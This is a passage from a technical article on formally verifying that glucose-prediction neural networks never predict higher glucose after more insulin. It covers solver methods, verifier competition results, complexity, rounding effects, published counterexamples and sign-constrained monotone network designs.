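- y ≤ p − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires p to be zero or negative. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal p, and the first requires p to be zero or positive. The limits l and u come from a quick calculation of the range of each weighted sum. If that range does not cross zero, the unit is always on or always off and needs no variable a.

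A solver handles these variables by branch and bound. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. This relaxed problem allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true one. If the bound is above zero, the solver picks a unit, sets its a to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and computes a new bound for each. It closes a branch when the bound is zero or less, or when the constraints contradict each other. If every branch closes, the property holds. If the solver finds an input at which z is positive without the relaxation, it has a counterexample and can stop.

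In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each unit. A pair with 32 units has about 4.3 billion combinations of on and off, though most are impossible or can be ruled out early. Dutta and colleagues reduced the work by alternating the solver with a faster search. Their tool searches from a starting input for one with a higher output, then uses the solver only to check whether any input exceeds the current best by more than a chosen tolerance. If none does, the tool reports the best value plus the tolerance as its upper bound. For a monotone network that bound is slightly above zero, so this method can't rule out a rise as large as the tolerance.

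### A worked example

Take an invented network with two inputs, the current glucose g and an insulin dose I:

F(g, I) = g + 20·ReLU(2I − g/50 + 2) − 30·ReLU(I)

Call its two units A, which is ReLU(2I − g/50 + 2), and B, which is ReLU(I). With δ = 0.1, compare two doses at a glucose of 100 mg/dL:

- For 1 unit of insulin, A outputs 2 and B outputs 1, so F = 100 + 40 − 30 = 110.
- For 1.1 units, A outputs 2.2 and B outputs 1.1, so F = 100 + 44 − 33 = 111.

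The extra 0.1 units raise the prediction by 1 mg/dL, which violates the property. When A is on, each unit of insulin raises the prediction by 40 mg/dL through A and lowers it by 30 through B. When A is off, only B's effect remains. A switches on when I exceeds g/100 − 1, so the prediction wrongly rises with insulin above 1 unit at 200 mg/dL, above half a unit at 150 mg/dL, and at every dose at 100 mg/dL or below. A test that used only high glucose and small doses would miss this error, which affects the most doses at low glucose, where extra insulin is most dangerous.

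A solver could find the violation by searching over g from 100 to 200 and both doses from 0 to 1.1 units. B never receives a negative number, so it needs no on/off variable. The weighted sum in A ranges from −2 to 2.2, so A needs one on/off variable in each copy.

1. The solver relaxes both variables. The largest z is then about 21 mg/dL, far above the true maximum, because the relaxed constraints let A output about 1.05 in the copy with the larger dose even when its weighted sum is 0.
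2. It switches A off in the copy with the larger dose. Then z = −20·y − 30·s, where y is A's output in the other copy. Neither y nor s can be negative, so z is at most 0 and the branch closes.
3. It switches A on in the copy with the larger dose. The extra dose raises A's output by at most 2s, so z is at most 40s − 30s = 10s, which is 1 mg/dL when s = 0.1. One input that reaches this value is g = 100 and I = 1.

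Three linear programs settle the question, and running the network at that last input confirms the rise from 110 to 111.

If we restrict the domain to glucose from 150 to 200 mg/dL and I from 0 to 0.4 units, the increased dose is at most 0.5. The weighted sum in A is then at most 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so A is off in both copies and the network reduces to g − 30·I. The difference z is −30·s, which lies between −3 and 0, so the property holds on this smaller domain.

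A verifier that bounds the two copies separately does not reach this conclusion. The copy with the smaller dose predicts between 138 and 200 mg/dL, and the copy with the larger dose predicts between 135 and 200. Subtracting these ranges puts z between −65 and 62, which suggests a possible rise of 62 mg/dL. This is a false alarm, because a rise of 62 would require the copy with the larger dose to receive a glucose reading of 200 while the other received 150, and both copies always receive the same reading.

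The verifier has to keep track of the inputs that the copies share. If it subtracts the formula g − 30·I from g − 30·I − 30·s, instead of subtracting their ranges, g and I cancel and leave −30·s. More precise ranges for the copies would not help, because 138 to 200 and 135 to 200 are already exact. Splitting the domain into smaller pieces doesn't solve the problem either, because if a piece spans w mg/dL of glucose and d units of insulin, the separate ranges allow a rise of w + 30·d, which shrinks with the piece but never reaches zero.

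### Exact verification, bound propagation and "unknown"

Mixed-integer programming is an exact method. It never certifies a false property (soundness), and with enough time it always reaches an answer (completeness). Marabou and nnenum are also exact. Marabou combines logical search with linear programming and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. Nnenum represents the whole set of inputs as a geometric shape called a star set and passes it through the network layer by layer. It tries coarser approximations first, and if those aren't enough, it splits the set wherever a unit could be either on or off.

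Bound propagation avoids the splitting. Its simplest form calculates a range for each unit from the ranges in the layer before, which is fast but ignores the fact that units share inputs. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries these linear bounds through the network, so that terms for inputs common to both copies can cancel. Every unit that could be either on or off still adds some error, and the errors accumulate in a deep network.

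*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared such approximations with an exact method on the ACAS Xu networks, which recommend turns to aircraft to avoid collisions. The exact method, based on star sets, proved or refuted one safety property for each of 45 networks in 1,371 seconds in total. An approximate version took 52 seconds and proved 29 networks safe. A method based on zonotopes, a simpler kind of shape, proved only two safe, and another approximation proved none. Some of the networks that the approximations failed to prove safe were in fact safe, but the bounds were too loose to show it.

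Verifiers return "unknown" in such cases. For example, when the NNV tool's approximation is inconclusive, it searches simulated runs for counterexamples and returns "unknown" if it finds none. For a glucose network, this result is not evidence that insulin's predicted effect has the right sign or the wrong one. Splitting the domain, allowing more time or switching to an exact method may settle the question.

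Tools such as α,β-CROWN combine bound propagation with branch and bound. They compute linear bounds for many branches at once on a graphics processor and split a branch further only if its bound is inconclusive. The "α" refers to adjusting the slopes of the straight lines to tighten the bounds, and the "β" to including each branch's on and off choices in the calculation. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass these bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

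| Method | What it can conclude | Why it may answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming, Marabou, nnenum | Proof or counterexample | It runs out of time or memory |
| Bound propagation alone | Proof only | The bounds are too loose, or the property is false |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Proof or counterexample | It runs out of time or memory |
| Search for counterexamples alone | Counterexample only | The search missed a violation, or none exists |

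Some tools report that a property holds without proving it for every input in the domain. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 verifier competition, samples the network and searches near the highest and lowest outputs. If the range it finds contains no violation, it reports that the property holds, though its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Either tool could still help a developer find errors.

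### How large a network current tools can handle

The annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. Nnenum, which uses no graphics processor and entered only about half of the benchmarks, came eleventh, and Marabou did not take part.

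The networks of Kushner and colleagues are far smaller than the ACAS Xu networks. Their basic network has about 200 weights and biases, while each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000, spread over 300 units. In the competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, and nnenum solved 183. A verifier should therefore easily handle a paired glucose network with 32 hidden units, although that network has 15 inputs and an ACAS Xu network has five.

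The number of weights in a larger network only partly predicts how hard it is to verify. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems, but each problem covered only tiny changes to a single image. Over such a small domain, most units stay on or stay off and need no branching. Many more units switch when a glucose property covers every reading from 40 to 400 mg/dL. Run time also doesn't always rise with the number of units. On one processor core, Dutta and colleagues' tool took about three and a half minutes for a network with 6,845 units and almost six hours for one with 3,822.

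The competition's cersyve benchmark is closer to the glucose problem in this respect, because its properties must hold over the entire range of states of a controlled system. Its networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Three tools solved all 12 problems. This is encouraging for small glucose networks, but it is little evidence that the tools can handle networks that take many hours of history as input.

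Several benchmarks include monotonicity. One tests it alongside other properties, on networks of 60,000 to 262,000 weights that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Seven tools solved all 62 of its problems, but its monotonicity properties cover only shifts of 5% to 20% from a given input. A benchmark new in 2026 checks monotonicity on 31 ACAS Xu networks. No tool outscored α,β-CROWN on it, and α,β-CROWN had the maximum score on every benchmark in its track.

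This new benchmark uses VNN-LIB 2.0, a file format that appeared in 2026 and lets a property refer to several applications of the same network. The earlier format did not allow this, and it could not express linear relations such as a limit of 25 mg/dL on the difference between neighbouring glucose readings. Users had to build such comparisons and relations into the network itself, as Kushner and colleagues did with their pair. PyRAT, which came third, added support for the new format and uses zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks.

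Verifiers have bugs of their own. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof can go unnoticed. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer can run two verifiers that use different methods and test them on networks with a planted violation.

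### Worst-case complexity

Complexity theory gives limits that apply to every verification algorithm. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, which earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already established. Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate lists which units are on and off in each copy of the network for some violation. Fixing that list makes the problem linear, so a linear program can find a violating input. Nobody knows of a certificate for "yes" that is always this short. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so an algorithm that was fast for every network would contradict the widely held belief that P ≠ NP.

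Wurm's proof converts a formula of true-or-false variables into a ReLU network whose output h is zero for every input if no assignment makes the formula true, and positive for some input if one does. He then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and a final unit that outputs ReLU(h − t). If h is always zero, the final output is also always zero, so it never decreases as t rises. If h is positive for some input, the final output there falls as t rises. A program that decides whether the output is monotone in t, meaning that it never decreases as t rises, therefore also decides whether the formula can be true, which is a standard hard problem.

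As Wurm notes, checking the monotonicity of an arbitrary ReLU network has the same complexity as certifying its robustness, and the same solvers apply once a front-end has translated the property. Developers of glucose networks can therefore use tools built mainly for image classifiers.

Monotonicity is harder to verify in networks with sigmoidal units, the smooth S-shaped functions often used in the recurrent networks common in glucose prediction. Wurm shows that the check is at least as hard as deciding whether a polynomial formula holds for all real numbers, a problem that researchers believe lies beyond co-NP. A verifier can divide a ReLU network into finitely many linear cases, but it can't do this with smooth curves. α,β-CROWN and similar tools can still enclose each curve between straight lines and split its range to tighten these bounds. This often works, but the tools aren't guaranteed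 to reach an answer for every network. A designer who needs that guarantee has a reason to choose ReLU units.

### Proofs about real numbers and arithmetic on a device

Most verification algorithms treat a network as a function computed in exact real arithmetic, but a pump or phone stores each weight with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. The verified function therefore differs slightly from the one the device computes. This difference matters most when a property holds with little or no margin, as a monotonicity property always does, because z is zero when s is zero.

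Rounding the weights can change the direction of an effect. Suppose a network like the invented one above adds 20.3·ReLU(2I) to its prediction and subtracts 40.7·ReLU(I). The prediction falls by 0.1 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, since 2 × 20.3 is 40.6. If a device stores weights in steps of 0.5, 20.3 becomes 20.5 and 40.7 becomes 40.5, so the prediction rises by 0.5 mg/dL per unit. Developers should therefore run the verifier on the weights that the device will store, after any compression, and repeat the check whenever those weights change.

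Rounding intermediate results inside the network can reverse the order of two predictions, since one term may round up while another rounds down. Rounding only the final prediction preserves monotonicity, because it can make two different predictions equal but cannot reverse their order.

Requiring a minimum drop in predicted glucose per unit of insulin rules out models that ignore insulin, and it can also protect against this rounding error. Suppose the pump delivers insulin in steps of 0.05 units, and a verifier has proved over the real numbers that each extra unit lowers the prediction by at least 1 mg/dL. One step then lowers it by at least 0.05 mg/dL. If the device's predictions are always within e mg/dL of the exact ones, they drop by at least 0.05 − 2e, so they still fall if e is below 0.025. Ordinary 32-bit numbers near 200 mg/dL are about 0.00002 apart, and a small network with moderate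 weights should stay well within this limit. An 8-bit format has only 256 values. If they covered 40 to 400 mg/dL, they would be about 1.4 mg/dL apart, and the margin would be far too small.

A developer can instead accept a small rise in predicted glucose. If each increase of up to 0.1 units of insulin can raise the prediction by at most 0.0001 mg/dL, going from 0 to 5 units can raise it by at most 0.005 mg/dL, which no sensor would detect. But a controller that searches for the best dose may still respond to the sign of a tiny difference, so it must also be designed to ignore differences of that size.

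Verifiers also round numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe how earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the domain, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that their reference calculation also uses rounded arithmetic, so whether a borderline counterexample counts can depend on the software that runs the network.

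PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. An exact proof about the device's own arithmetic would be stronger, but it is harder in theory. Wurm cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that places verification with fixed-width numbers, for properties written in terms of individual bits, in a class believed to be harder than co-NP. Memory faults and other errors can also change the stored weights. Wurm shows that proving a ReLU network safe for every set of weights within given ranges is as hard as the polynomial problem that makes sigmoidal networks difficult. A proof for one set of weights therefore needs a separate safeguard, such as a checksum that detects when the stored weights have changed.

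## What the checks found in glucose-prediction networks

In 2020, Kushner and colleagues ran a verifier on three small networks that they had trained on patients' records. The networks were about equally accurate. In two of them, the verifier found input histories for which an extra 0.1 units of insulin raises the predicted glucose, sometimes by about 25 mg/dL. It proved that this never happens in the third network, whose weights Kushner's team had constrained during training.

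### Three networks with the same accuracy

The records come from the observation period of a trial of a dosing-advice system, which Breton, Patek and colleagues reported in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Insulin Informed Advisory System with Automated Titration* (2018). The 2020 paper gives the number of participants as 24 and, two sentences later, as 29 adults and adolescents aged 11 to 57. *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Kushner, Breton and Sankaranarayanan, describes data from the same trial, with the same average of 37.8 days per person, for 24 people aged 21 to 62. The correct number is therefore probably 24, and the networks may have learned only from adults' data.

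All three networks predict glucose 60 minutes ahead from the half hour of readings and doses described earlier. M1 is a plain network with two layers of eight units. M2 splits the first layer into one part that receives only glucose and one that receives only insulin, then joins them in the second layer. This imitates physiological models, which first combine past doses into an estimate of the insulin still active. M3 has the same split, but its training also restricts the signs of the weights that carry insulin's effect, to force that effect in the right direction. Training one network took about 11 minutes on a laptop.

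| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Can extra insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, plain | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| M2, split | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| M3, split with sign constraints | 46 | 61% | No |
| Repeating the latest reading | 56 | 58% | No |

M3 has the lowest share of predictions within 20%, so someone choosing a network on accuracy would have no reason to prefer it. None of the networks is much better on that measure than repeating the latest reading.

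The verifier searched the domain described earlier, once for each of the seven insulin entries. Neighbouring glucose readings could differ by at most 25 mg/dL, and only the entry under test could exceed 0.1 units. M2's worst violation was in the entry from 15 minutes earlier, where the prediction can rise at a rate of about 250 mg/dL per unit of insulin. A unit of insulin typically lowers glucose by 10 to 50 mg/dL over several hours, so the network's response there is in the wrong direction and at least five times too large.

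This problem isn't limited to tiny networks like these. Zhang and colleagues added a two-unit correction bolus of insulin to the inputs of an LSTM, a common recurrent network. The extra insulin should not have raised the glucose forecasts, but about 99% of them rose.

### How to read a counterexample

Kushner and colleagues published two counterexamples for M2, one with a glucose history that the solver constructed and one with glucose readings from a patient's record.

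| Minutes before the prediction | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Predicted glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constructed glucose history** | 176 | 151 | 176 | 151 | 127 | 102 | 77 | |
| Insulin, smaller dose | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 287 |
| Insulin, larger dose | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 313 |
| **Recorded glucose history** | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
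| Insulin, smaller dose | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 |
| Insulin, larger dose | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 |

The two inputs in each pair differ only in the dose 15 minutes before the prediction, so only that dose can account for the rise of about 26 mg/dL. Running the network to confirm the two predictions requires the solver's unrounded values. In the constructed history, the printed doses differ by 0.11 units, although the search allowed at most 0.1, presumably because they were rounded for the table.

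In the recorded history, the glucose readings are real, but the solver chose the insulin doses to make the rise as large as possible. The example therefore shows that M2 has the wrong sign for glucose readings that occurred, at doses that a pump could plausibly have delivered but that the patient didn't necessarily receive.

The predictions are odd even before the extra insulin is added. In the constructed history, glucose has dropped to 77 and is falling by 5 mg/dL a minute, yet M2 predicts 287 an hour later. In the recorded one, it predicts a rise from 43 to 181. A patient who drinks juice can recover that far, and the network may have learned such recoveries from records that left out the juice. But a controller that relies on this prediction would have no forecast of low glucose to act on. Monotonicity does not rule out this error, because a network could predict 181 from this history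 and still lower its prediction when insulin is added.

Both of these predictions are already high, so a controller using M2 would reduce the insulin to get a lower one, which happens to be right for someone at 43 mg/dL. The solver maximized the rise, but the largest rise need not be the most dangerous. A developer can find cases in which a controller would give insulin to raise a low prediction by requiring the prediction for the smaller dose to be below 70 mg/dL, which a mixed-integer solver can handle as one more linear inequality.

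A counterexample is a single worst case, which is little evidence of how often the network goes wrong. In the check on recorded histories, the researchers solved a separate problem for each of the 10,800 sets of readings, so they could have counted how many contain a violation. They report only the largest rise and the largest fall across all of them.

### A real history outside the "reasonable" domain

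The largest rises on the recorded histories were nearly the same as on the original domain, so the violations in M1 and M2 do not depend on unrealistic zigzags like the one in the constructed history.

The recorded counterexample also shows that the original domain was too narrow. The last two readings in the counterexample are 72 and 43, a drop of 29 mg/dL in five minutes, which exceeds the study's limit of 25. The calculation is still correct, because the researchers removed that limit when they fixed the readings to recorded values, but a proof over the original domain would not have covered this patient's history. The domain was also too wide, since it included the zigzag.

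The sensor may have recorded a drop that did not happen in the patient's blood. The previous five changes were between 1 and 3 mg/dL, and 43 is close to 40, the lowest value the sensor can report. A sudden fall after such a slow decline is often a sensor error, which can happen when someone lies on the sensor. Other readings in the data are doubtful too. The most common glucose value in the training set is 400, the sensor's upper limit, and *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction* notes that the spikes in frequency at 40 and 400 may not reflect correct glucose values.

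In a device, the network receives the sensor's reading whether or not the drop was real, so the proof's domain has to cover what sensors report, including their errors. "Physiologically reasonable" limits describe the body and can exclude readings that the network will receive. A developer can widen the limits to include these readings, or have the device intercept any change above 25 mg/dL before it reaches the network. Interception then becomes part of the safety argument, and the device needs a safe action for intercepted readings, because a filter that dismisses 43 mg/dL as an error will sometimes dismiss a real emergency.

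A simple precaution before running the verifier is to count the recorded histories that fall outside the proposed domain and look at each kind. That would have revealed the drop to 43.

Such a test matters even when the verdict doesn't change. Kushner and colleagues also tried the tighter limit of 15 mg/dL between readings. M1's results barely changed, but M2's largest rise shrank by about 15 mg/dL. This result alone would make M2's fault look much milder than it is, because the recorded history still produces a rise of 26 mg/dL.

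### Why the violations are larger at low and normal glucose

The checks used the limit of 15 mg/dL and covered three glucose ranges separately: low (40 to 70), normal (70 to 180) and high (180 to 300). M1 and M2 violated the property in all three. The rises were much larger at low and normal glucose, where extra insulin does the most harm, than at high glucose.

Part of the explanation may be a lack of low glucose values in the training set, where they made up only 6% of the total. *Enhanced blood glucose levels prediction with a smartwatch* describes an earlier neural network that predicted episodes of high glucose accurately but missed low ones, possibly for the same reason.

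A lack of data can't explain, though, why the violations were larger in the normal range than in the range from 180 to 300, because the normal range contained 44% of the values and the higher range 32%. The researchers' other explanation fits better. At high glucose, many boluses are corrections without food, so the records show glucose falling after insulin, but at normal glucose, most boluses come with meals, which raise glucose. Adding more records of the same kind would not fix this, because most of their boluses at normal glucose would also come with meals.

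The insulin data are even more uneven. The largest entry in the training set was 5.17 units, so the data span the tested range of 0 to 5 units. But 98% of the entries were below 0.1 units, which leaves only 2% to cover nearly all of that range. A minimum and a maximum describe training data poorly, so a developer should also check how many records lie in each part of the domain.

The results suggest that the worst violations occur at small doses rather than meal-sized ones. Raising the upper limit on the tested dose from 5 to 10 units left the worst cases unchanged, and both published counterexamples involve less than a third of a unit. A slope of 250 mg/dL per unit also could not hold up to large doses, since five units would then raise the prediction by 1,250 mg/dL. M2 may treat any entry above the basal level as a sign of a bolus, and so of a meal, which would make its prediction jump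 at small doses and change little at larger ones. The study did not test this explanation.

### What checking one bolus at a time leaves unproved

To refute monotonicity, one violation is enough, so the limits on the other six insulin entries do not weaken the result for M1 and M2. They would matter if a network had passed. A proof on this domain covers one bolus surrounded by basal entries of at most 0.1 units. As well as a second bolus within the half hour, it would leave out several ordinary situations:

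- A basal entry of 0.1 units every five minutes amounts to 1.2 units an hour, and some adults need more than that.
- Many pumps can spread a meal bolus over an hour or longer, which puts more than 0.1 units into several entries in a row.
- An automated system that responds to rising glucose may also raise its delivery for several entries in a row.

Letting all seven entries range up to 5 units and repeating the check for each would fix this. It should still be feasible because the network is so small. The extra checks are unnecessary for M3, because the signs of its weights guarantee the direction for every combination of doses.

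Even that stronger proof would not cover the timing of insulin. Moving a unit of insulin from half an hour ago to the present lowers one input and raises another, so monotonicity does not determine how the prediction should change. A controller that chooses when to deliver insulin depends on comparing the two timings. The proof also would not cover a bolus from 45 minutes ago, which is still working but is not among the network's inputs.

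### The runs on simulated patients

In 2022, Bagheri and colleagues tested a network trained on simulated patients against their own list of requirements. They generated 40 days of data for each of 30 patients with Simglucose, an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator. They discarded ten patients because their data contained negative glucose values, which are impossible.

The main network in the simulated study has 36 inputs, two hidden layers of eight units and six outputs. Its RMSE was 3.03 mg/dL, far below the study's limit of 12 mg/dL. Errors on real patients are several times larger. The smartwatch paper cites an earlier model with an RMSE of 22.6 mg/dL at 30 minutes. For the main model of Zhang and colleagues, the median of the participants' mean absolute errors at 30 minutes was 15 to 16 mg/dL, and RMSE is never lower than mean absolute error. Some of the gap arises because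 five of the six outputs in the simulated study predict glucose less than 30 minutes ahead. The rest is probably because the virtual patients are much simpler than real ones. The simulator records all their meals, and they never exercise.

Despite this accuracy, the network violated every property over the full ranges of the data. Bagheri and colleagues then checked the versions that they had tuned by trial and error, both on this network and on a larger one with 128 and 64 units in its hidden layers. They published these results:

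| Claim | Past glucose readings (mg/dL) | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring glucose values differ by at most 20 | 130 to 180 | Holds | Holds |
| Neighbouring glucose values differ by at most 20 | 109 to 180 | Holds | Holds, after 16 days |
| After 5 units of insulin in the oldest entry, the prediction is at most 230 | 212 to 230 | Fails | Holds |
| After 5 units of insulin in the latest entry, the prediction is at most 230 | 211 to 220 | Holds | Holds |
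| After 5 units of insulin in the latest entry, the prediction is below 220 | 212 to 222 | Holds | Fails |
| After a meal of 20 in the latest entry, the prediction is above 210 | exactly 180 | Fails | Holds |
| After a meal of 20 in the latest entry, the prediction is above 200 | exactly 180 | Holds | Holds |
| After a meal of 20 in the latest entry, the prediction is above 200 | 180 to 183 | Fails | Holds |

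The two networks' results differ on four of the eight claims. Comparing their accuracy would probably not have revealed this, because the other layer sizes that the researchers tried had almost the same RMSE, between 3.03 and 3.27 mg/dL. Each result therefore applies only to the specific set of weights that was checked.

The larger network fails only once in the table, but this does not show that it models physiology better. The insulin claims limit the predicted glucose level instead of comparing predictions at two insulin doses, so a network that predicts correctly could still fail one of them.

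Two of the meal claims hardly require a verifier. Every glucose reading is exactly 180 mg/dL and the meal and insulin are fixed, so each of the 36 inputs has only one possible value and running the network once is enough to check the claims. The verdicts show that the small network predicts more than 200 but no more than 210 mg/dL for this history, while the larger one predicts more than 210. When the readings could vary by 3 mg/dL, which is less than the error of real sensors, the small network no longer always predicted more than 200.

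The claims about the rate of change cover many more histories, but they restrict insulin and meal entries to values from 0 to 1. If the units are the same as in the other claims, where a bolus is 5 and a meal is 20, the proofs leave out ordinary meals and meal boluses, after which glucose changes fastest.

The range of glucose readings a proof covers can greatly affect its running time. For the larger network, the verifier nnenum stopped with an error on both rate claims, so the researchers switched to Marabou. They describe its running time for readings from 130 to 180 as fast enough, but when they extended the range down to 109, the proof took 16 days on a desktop computer. The network has about 13,400 weights and biases, roughly as many as an ACAS Xu aircraft network, for which the best current tools settle each competition problem in under two minutes. Those tools might finish this proof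 much faster than Marabou did, but the comparison is only a rough guide because this network has 36 inputs and an ACAS Xu network has five.

### What a tuned property is worth

If a developer adjusts a property until a network passes, the pass is weak evidence of conformance, for the same reason that low error on training data is weak evidence of accuracy. The proof is still valid, and it can serve as a regression test to show whether retraining has changed the network's behaviour.

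A fairer test is to choose the property using one network and then apply it unchanged to others. The table above contains a small example of this, in which the smaller network satisfied five claims and the larger network satisfied four of those. This is limited evidence, because one of the four concerns a single history, and the insulin claim among them would also hold for a network that ignores insulin.

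Narrowing the input domain can be legitimate if the reason does not depend on the result of the check. A developer might exclude readings that the sensor cannot produce or that the device never passes to the network. Neither reason justifies a range of 109 to 180 mg/dL, since patients' glucose reaches 108 every day. A device could switch to a simpler controller outside that range, and the proof would then cover every input the network receives. But the network would be inactive at low and high glucose, when dosing decisions matter most.

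A developer should also report the failures that led to the narrower domain and the inputs removed to make the network pass. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads "the prediction changes by at most 20 mg/dL between readings" may not know that the network failed over the full range of the data.

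## Building networks that conform by design

Kushner and colleagues checked three networks, and only M3 passed. The signs of its weights already guaranteed that it would. Fixing the signs gives the strongest guarantee of any method because it holds for every input. Other methods keep predictions close to a trusted model or penalize responses with the wrong sign during training, and their guarantees are weaker.

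### Why M3 cannot predict a rise from extra insulin

In M3, whose first layer has separate units for glucose and insulin, the weights on the insulin entries must be zero or negative, and the weights in the second layer and the output unit must be zero or positive. The weights on the glucose readings can have any sign. Suppose one insulin entry rises and everything else stays the same:

1. The weighted sum in each insulin unit falls or stays the same. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the unit's output also falls or stays the same. The glucose units do not change.
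2. The second-layer units add up these outputs with weights of zero or more, so their own outputs fall or stay the same.
3. The output unit does the same, so the prediction cannot rise.

Kushner and colleagues state the general rule for any network whose units are monotone, meaning that a unit's output never falls when its weighted sum rises. Follow each path of connections from an input to the output and multiply the weights along it. If every product is zero or negative, the output never rises with that input. For a ReLU network, this follows from the chain rule:

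∂F/∂I = sum over all paths of (product of the weights) × (product of the units' slopes)

The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so no term in the sum can be positive. The formula does not apply at the network's corners, but the prediction has no jumps there. As I rises, the prediction follows connected straight segments, none of which slopes upward.

The proof does not need an input domain, so it also covers the cases that the verifier's domain left out.

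Ordinary training would soon break the sign rules, because each step moves every weight in whatever direction reduces the error. M3's training therefore clips the weights after each step, resetting any with the wrong sign to zero. If an insulin weight is −0.02 and a step adds 0.05, the weight becomes 0.03 and is clipped to 0. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes a common alternative, in which training adjusts an unrestricted number and the network uses its absolute value or square as the weight. An insulin weight would need a minus sign in front.

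### Networks that conform by ignoring insulin

A sign rule allows a weight of zero, and training on confounded records pushes insulin weights towards zero. When patients take boluses with meals, a positive insulin weight would reduce the training error, so training keeps raising the weight, and clipping resets it to zero whenever it becomes positive. If all the insulin weights end at zero, the network satisfies the rule only because it ignores insulin.

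ReLU units can also get stuck at zero output. Insulin doses are never negative, so a unit with non-positive weights and no positive bias (the constant added to its sum) outputs zero for every dose. Its slope is also zero, so training cannot bring it back. Sartor and colleagues describe this problem and say the starting biases need careful tuning to avoid it.

With a positive bias b and a weight of −w, the unit outputs b − w·I until the dose I reaches b/w, and zero from then on. The predicted effect of insulin in a network like M3 therefore stops growing at some dose. Above that dose, the network predicts the same glucose for a large dose as for a much larger one, so a controller that has not reached its glucose target has no basis for choosing the smaller dose and needs a separate limit on insulin.

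Kushner and colleagues found that M3 responded less to insulin than M1 and M2 did. Some of that difference is an improvement, since much of M2's response had the wrong sign, but it is also a reason to check the size of M3's response. A developer can guarantee a minimum effect by subtracting m·I from the output of a monotone network, where I is the insulin dose and m is a positive constant. The original output never rises with insulin, so each additional unit lowers the new output by at least m, at every dose.

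### The dose-response curves that M3 excludes

M3's signs also make the network convex, meaning that its value halfway between two inputs is never above the average of its values at those inputs. This follows from three facts: linear functions are convex, adding convex functions with weights of zero or more gives another convex function, and applying ReLU to a convex function keeps it convex because ReLU is itself convex and never decreases.

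Each first-layer unit in M3 applies ReLU to a linear function, so its output is convex whatever the signs of its weights. The second layer and the output unit combine these outputs with nonnegative weights, so the prediction is convex in all 14 inputs together.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) notes that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can fit a monotone function arbitrarily badly if the function is not convex. In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) conclude that requiring non-negative weights severely limits which monotone functions a ReLU network can express.

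For a single insulin entry, a convex falling curve is steepest at the smallest doses and then flattens, which suits an effect with diminishing returns. Convexity rules out a curve that stays flat at first and falls later, including an S-shaped one.

The sensor itself can produce a curve that is flat at first, because it reports any glucose level above 400 mg/dL as 400. Suppose a patient's glucose would reach 460 without insulin and each unit lowers it by 30. The sensor would then show 400 after no insulin, 400 after 2 units and 340 after 4 units. A convex network's prediction for 2 units cannot exceed the average of its predictions for 0 and 4 units. The sensor's readings for 0 and 4 units average 370, which is 30 below its reading for 2 units, so at least one of the network's three predictions must be wrong by 15 mg/dL or more.

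Convexity also conflicts with the way insulin and glucose interact in the Bergman model, where insulin removes more glucose when more is present. Suppose each unit lowers the forecast by 10% of the current level:

- At 100 mg/dL with no insulin, the forecast is 100.
- At 200 mg/dL with 2 units, it is 160.
- At 150 mg/dL with 1 unit, halfway between these, it is 135.

The average of the first two forecasts is 130 mg/dL, so a convex network cannot match all three and must be wrong by at least 2.5 mg/dL on at least one of them.

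None of this showed in M3's test error, which was the same as M1's. But those records contain so few boluses that the test could hardly measure how well the network fits the curve for larger doses.

### Monotone networks that are not convex

The rule about paths allows other sign patterns. A designer could make the first-layer insulin weights positive or zero, the weights from those units to the second layer negative or zero, and the output weights positive or zero. Every product is still zero or negative, so extra insulin still cannot raise the prediction. A network of M3's size could then contain this function:

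160 + 40·max(0, 1 − max(0, I − 1))

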